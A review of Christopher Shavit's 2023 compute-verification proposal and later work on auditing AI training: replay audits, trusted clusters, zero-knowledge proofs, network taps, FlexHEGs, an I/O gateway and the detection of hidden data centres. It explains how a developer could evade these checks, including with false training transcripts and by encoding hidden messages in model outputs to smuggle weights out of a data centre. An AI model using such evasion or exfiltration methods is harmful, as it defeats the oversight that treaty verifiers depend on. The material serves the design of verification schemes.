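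Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did this for a much larger run in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s over about a month. They fixed the order of every sum, so anyone can replay any single step on one ordinary computer, even with a different kind of processor, and get the same result to the last bit. If the developer used one undeclared document in a step, an auditor's replay of that step will not match the original result.

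Exact replay would simplify Shavit's scheme, because the Verifier could hash the shard from its own re-run and compare it with the hash from the chip, without allowing for small differences. The Verifier would still need the rules about seeds and starting weights, because a false transcript that begins from secretly trained weights can also replay exactly.

On the full cluster, Donaghy and colleagues trained about five times more slowly than they could have with standard optimised software. Shavit thought that Provers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and a fivefold slowdown is an overhead of 400%. Some of the slowdown comes from making results match across different kinds of hardware, which would be unnecessary if the Verifier used the same chips as the Prover. Even then, a Verifier with a small cluster would have to add up the contributions of thousands of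 chips in the original order. The run also used well under a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute.

Other recent work re-runs only a sample of the training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but only for a type of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. A small random sample can easily miss false steps. By the paper's figures, an auditor who checks 10 steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of selecting a single false step, and a 41% chance of selecting at least one if ten are false.

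Xia and colleagues therefore used the developer's records to pick out suspicious steps to check. In two experiments with altered learning rates, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with purely random sampling. But when the developer skipped updates, the records rarely looked unusual, and in one case the audit took 38% longer. It seems that a Verifier who follows warning signs should still make a good share of its checks at random.

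Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) also combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replay. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee replays random segments and accepts small differences within a limit set in advance. All of these experiments were far smaller than the training runs that an international agreement would aim to detect.

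### Checking without seeing the data

Most of these experiments let the auditor see the data and weights, which a company or government with secrets would refuse. Shavit's solution is the trusted cluster, an isolated set of chips with no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. The check works as follows:

1. The Prover reports the snapshot hashes from its chips, together with hashes of the settings, checkpoints and data in the matching transcripts. It may also have to disclose how far apart the checkpoints are, so that the Verifier can spot unusual segments.
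2. The Verifier inspects its sample of chips and chooses which segments to re-run.
3. The Verifier gives the hashes to the trusted cluster, and the Prover loads the real data. The cluster hashes the data and confirms that they match.
4. The cluster re-runs the chosen segments. To check a snapshot, it starts from an earlier checkpoint, trains up to the moment of the snapshot, and tests whether the relevant part of the result is within ε of the recorded shard.
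5. The cluster outputs only "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation.
6. If the transcript passes, the cluster runs further programs to check the rules themselves, for example by testing the finished model on agreed benchmarks or examining a sample of its data.

The Prover has to keep the recorded shards as well as their hashes, because comparing hashes can show that two shards are identical but not that they are nearly identical.

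The Prover must also store its transcripts until the Verifier has checked them. One checkpoint may take up terabytes, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and restarting the training also requires the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. The Prover must store transcripts for small runs too, because without them nobody can tell whether a shard came from a minor experiment or a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues nevertheless expect storage to cost little.

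The amount of computing the Verifier needs depends on how much of the training it re-runs. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month would take about 390 H100s at full speed, and more in practice. Repeating 1% of a run of Chinchilla's size would take only two or three, although the cluster must also have enough memory to hold the model. Shavit expects the total computing needed for verification to grow in proportion to the Prover's. He warns that very strict verification may make countries less willing to comply, and suggests looking for tests that use less computing and lead to full re-runs only when something seems wrong.

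Building a cluster that both sides trust may be harder than paying for it. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the things that governments would need to start developing early. This concern seems justified, at least between rival states. The Prover has to be sure that its most valuable secrets cannot leak from the cluster, and the Verifier has to be sure that the cluster cannot report a false pass. Both sides would depend on AI chips from the same supply chain that makes the logging firmware hard to trust. The cluster's small size helps, since the two sides could examine and guard a few hundred chips far more closely than millions.

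A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, so it could in principle remove the need for trust. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for long training runs, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, still describe proving the full training of a large language model as requiring too much computation to be practical. They prove properties of the finished model instead. For a model with 13 billion weights, generating the proof took 131 seconds for the operations they covered, and checking it took less than half a second. A Prover could use this method to show how well a secret model performs on an agreed text, but not what data or how much compute went into training it.

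## How the paper was received and what later work made of it

People concerned with AI risk were the first to discuss the paper publicly, mostly on online forums. *What would a compute monitoring plan look like?*, a 2023 forum post made up largely of extracts, recommended it as one of the most detailed public write-ups on compute governance, the attempt to govern AI through the chips it needs. In April 2023 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wrote that Shavit's proposal felt like the best AI governance proposal he could recall.

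### Early objections

The most technical criticism came from a forum reader who pointed out that Shavit defines a proof-of-training-transcript but does not construct one. The reader wrote that someone who skimmed the paper might think chipmakers could build the system in a few years, when it would take substantial advances in cryptography. The best general methods of proving a computation correct took several orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, which would cancel most of the advantage of a fast chip. The reader also recalled earlier policies that had relied on special chips and failed, such as the one behind the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip designed to let the government decrypt communications.

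The first part of this is right, but the point about how much computation such proofs need mostly doesn't apply to the design, which re-runs samples of the training instead. It applies better to an alternative that another reader suggested, in which zero-knowledge proofs would link each checkpoint to the next. That reader hoped the proofs would be fast enough in five to ten years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, now argue that the approach can work for the largest models, whereas Liang and colleagues still consider it impractical for a full training run.

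Other readers objected that a government could buy the chips, disable the monitoring and bet that nobody would go to war over it, or that a company could train an acceptable model on monitored chips, then fine-tune it elsewhere for a fraction of the cost. Shavit concedes both gaps. A commenter on *What would a compute monitoring plan look like?* objected that no Western regulator had the legal power to demand the necessary information. The closest existing proposal was the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which the commenter did not think treated compute as a measure of risk. The final Act does, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so this objection is now somewhat weaker.

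Curtis and Wyckoff were more favourable. They call the design a promising model for international verification and restate it without proposing an alternative. But they worry that chips sold for other purposes, such as medical technology, might become good enough to train harmful models as AI computing gets cheaper. A registry would then have to consider a chip's capabilities as well as its intended use.

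In a reply to a reader, Curtis and Wyckoff also noted that the United States and its allies control most of the advanced chip supply chain. These countries could require their companies to build in the monitoring and require certain buyers to accept it. That would probably spread the hardware faster than persuasion would. However, Shavit describes the scheme as non-coercive, and buyers who must accept inspections to get chips have less freedom to refuse than that description suggests.

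### Who took up the work, and which parts they used

Several people whom Shavit thanked in the paper later wrote about the same problem. Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025) with two others, and they thank Shavit for comments. Brundage also contributed to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published the same month. Tim Fist co-wrote a 2024 report on governing AI through chips. He later appeared on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *We Need AI Treaties*, about the verification technology that the United States and China would need before they could trust each other's promises.

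Shavit's own work moved from chip inspection to model testing and company safety rules. According to his MATS profile, he began at OpenAI as a technical policy researcher and then joined its national security policy team. There he led the company's dealings with the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and helped update the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

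Later researchers have used separate parts of the 2023 design. Baker and colleagues draw on it for the kinds of rules a Verifier could check, for re-running segments of training, for trusted clusters and for ways to stop a Prover from deleting a chip's records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite it for re-running declared work, for proof of training and for tracking chips from the factory.

The weight snapshot has been less influential. Baker and colleagues describe in detail how a chip could record its own activity by signing a certificate that states which code and data produced a given model. This certificate contains much more than a snapshot, but the chip's software has to analyze the program it is running well enough to confirm the Prover's description, which is still an unsolved problem. The Prover might also delete an incriminating certificate. To guard against this, the chip could keep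 a secure count of the certificates it has issued, or the Verifier could check that the certificates account for all the time the chips were working.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals for international agreements, tracking chips also has wider support than checking transcripts. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, four include some form of proof of training, and three include re-running declared work. Not all of these ideas come from Shavit.

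### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four questions:

- Did the Prover really do the computing that it declared?
- Did that computing comply with the rules?
- Did the Prover's known data centres do any large undeclared work?
- Does the Prover have data centres or large collections of chips that it has not declared?

A Prover who wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest answer to any of the four questions. Shavit uses a single chain of guarantees to answer all four. Baker and colleagues instead propose six largely independent layers, each of which should eventually be enough to answer every question.

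| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip records or certifies its own work | Today's chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors | The Verifier compares the work declared with the work the chips appear to have done | Measurements are imprecise |
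| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | A violator may use a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States look for violations themselves | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. They work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. As AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will know about a violation, and these layers will weaken.

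### Moving the recording outside the chip

Shavit's firmware runs on the same chip that it monitors, so improving security may slow the AI chip or delay its release. A separate device avoids this conflict because its designers can put security first. Both sides can also examine it, and data centres can attach it to chips they already own, which is a considerable advantage because millions of chips are already in use.

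The disadvantage is that an outside device has to infer what the chip is doing. A network tap records samples of the data that pass through a cable. Links between individual chips carry terabytes a second through proprietary hardware that would need redesigning to fit a tap. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to tap, but a tap there misses everything that happens inside each server. Even at that rate, a device that kept all the data would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Encryption would make the recordings useless unless the Prover shared the keys. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

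Power sensors are a simpler method. The Verifier uses them to estimate how much work the chips did, then checks whether the declared work accounts for it. The warning signs are that the declared work took longer than it should have, the chips used too much electricity, or the detailed pattern of the readings looks wrong for that kind of work. Sensors cannot show what a training run contained, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-running segments of the training on trusted chips.

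Small errors matter because the totals are so large. An estimate off by 5% would let a company hide as much work as the 5% exemption considered earlier. Baker and colleagues therefore expect outside devices to be most useful early in an agreement, while a small share of undeclared work is still tolerable.

"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious version. In the design that Ansari describes, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. It can count operations, hash the training data and block forbidden work. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some variant is feasible, but they warn that strong physical protection could take several years. The design goes beyond Shavit's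 aims, because the ability to block work gives whoever controls the device power over the Prover's data centre.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also favours combining purpose-built devices in data centres with a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run checks without revealing secrets. This verified data centre closely resembles Shavit's trusted cluster. The initiative's report concludes that, with serious effort, verifying AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years.

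### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one such device in detail. It would sit on every link between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world, and would process traffic as follows:

1. It overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary identification numbers. The replacements come from random numbers that the Prover and the Verifier generate together, so neither can choose them.
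2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets can also carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.
4. The Verifier later picks some of the hashes. The Prover has to supply the data behind them to a secure facility, which re-runs the corresponding work and checks that the results match.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter divides the light in a fibre, giving the Prover a copy of everything that goes to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The Verifier can check in the same way that the Prover has not altered the hashes.

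The audit relies on random sampling, as Shavit's does. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false one, however much traffic the data centre handles.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers that AI models give. Because of hardware noise, the check has to tolerate small differences between runs, so a Prover could encode a secret message by choosing among the permitted outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the outputs exactly reproducible would prevent most of this. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

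The gateway is designed mainly for data centres that serve AI models to customers. It is less suited to Shavit's original purpose because it makes the results of secret work hard to remove but does not directly prevent the work. A Prover could train a forbidden model and use it inside the building, as long as it needed to send out only very short results. Cankaya and colleagues would add taps inside the data centre to address this. They have not yet tested the full design, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their main text builds on Baker and colleagues and does not cite Shavit.

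### Finding the chips that nobody declared

All of these devices monitor chips the Verifier already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding unknown chips will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. Known chips can be monitored individually however low the limit is, and new chips come from only a few factories, but a hidden data centre gets harder to find as it gets smaller.

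A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one study of satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

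How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed amount, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At full speed, hidden clusters would reach those limits in the following times (real training runs would take longer):

| Limit | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
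| 10²⁵ FLOP | 116 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ are therefore looking for facilities that are hard to hide, but a cluster too small for satellites to pick out could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ within months.

The figure of 10,000 H100s could be too high or too low. It rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their argument is about which task gets harder fastest, not which is hardest now. They consider monitoring of known chips sufficient partly because inspectors could shut down the whole facility as a last resort. A Verifier who wants permitted training to continue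 still has to solve the problem of false transcripts.

### What is ready, and what anyone has adopted

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. The parts of Shavit's design are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
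| Software checks on a chip's location | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development |
| Proof of training | Requires research and development |

Location checks are easy to confuse with Shavit's proposal because both involve a chip reporting to an outside server, but location checks don't show what the chip has computed. To check a location, a server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers around the world could do this for less than a million dollars over several years. The method could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip abroad and help keep a registry accurate between inspections, but a chip in an approved data centre could take part in a forbidden training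 run and still pass.

Laws have not gone as far as Shavit's proposal. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. The American reporting rules lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025, and the British arrangements are voluntary. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the reliance on self-reporting to the lack of any technical method for verifying training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out the case for verification through compute, but carries a disclaimer that its recommendations are not UN positions.

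Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. NVIDIA's H100 checks that its firmware carries a valid signature and can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. It also has counters that track its operations, but these are for debugging and would be easy to tamper with. Ansari considers the chip's secure mode better suited to small checks than to training runs across thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that issues a limited form of training certificate, and a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. Neither gives an inspector a full record of what a company's chips have trained.

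Funding has been modest for a task of this size. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly in 2025. They found little or no work under way in early 2025 on most of the specific research problems they listed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.
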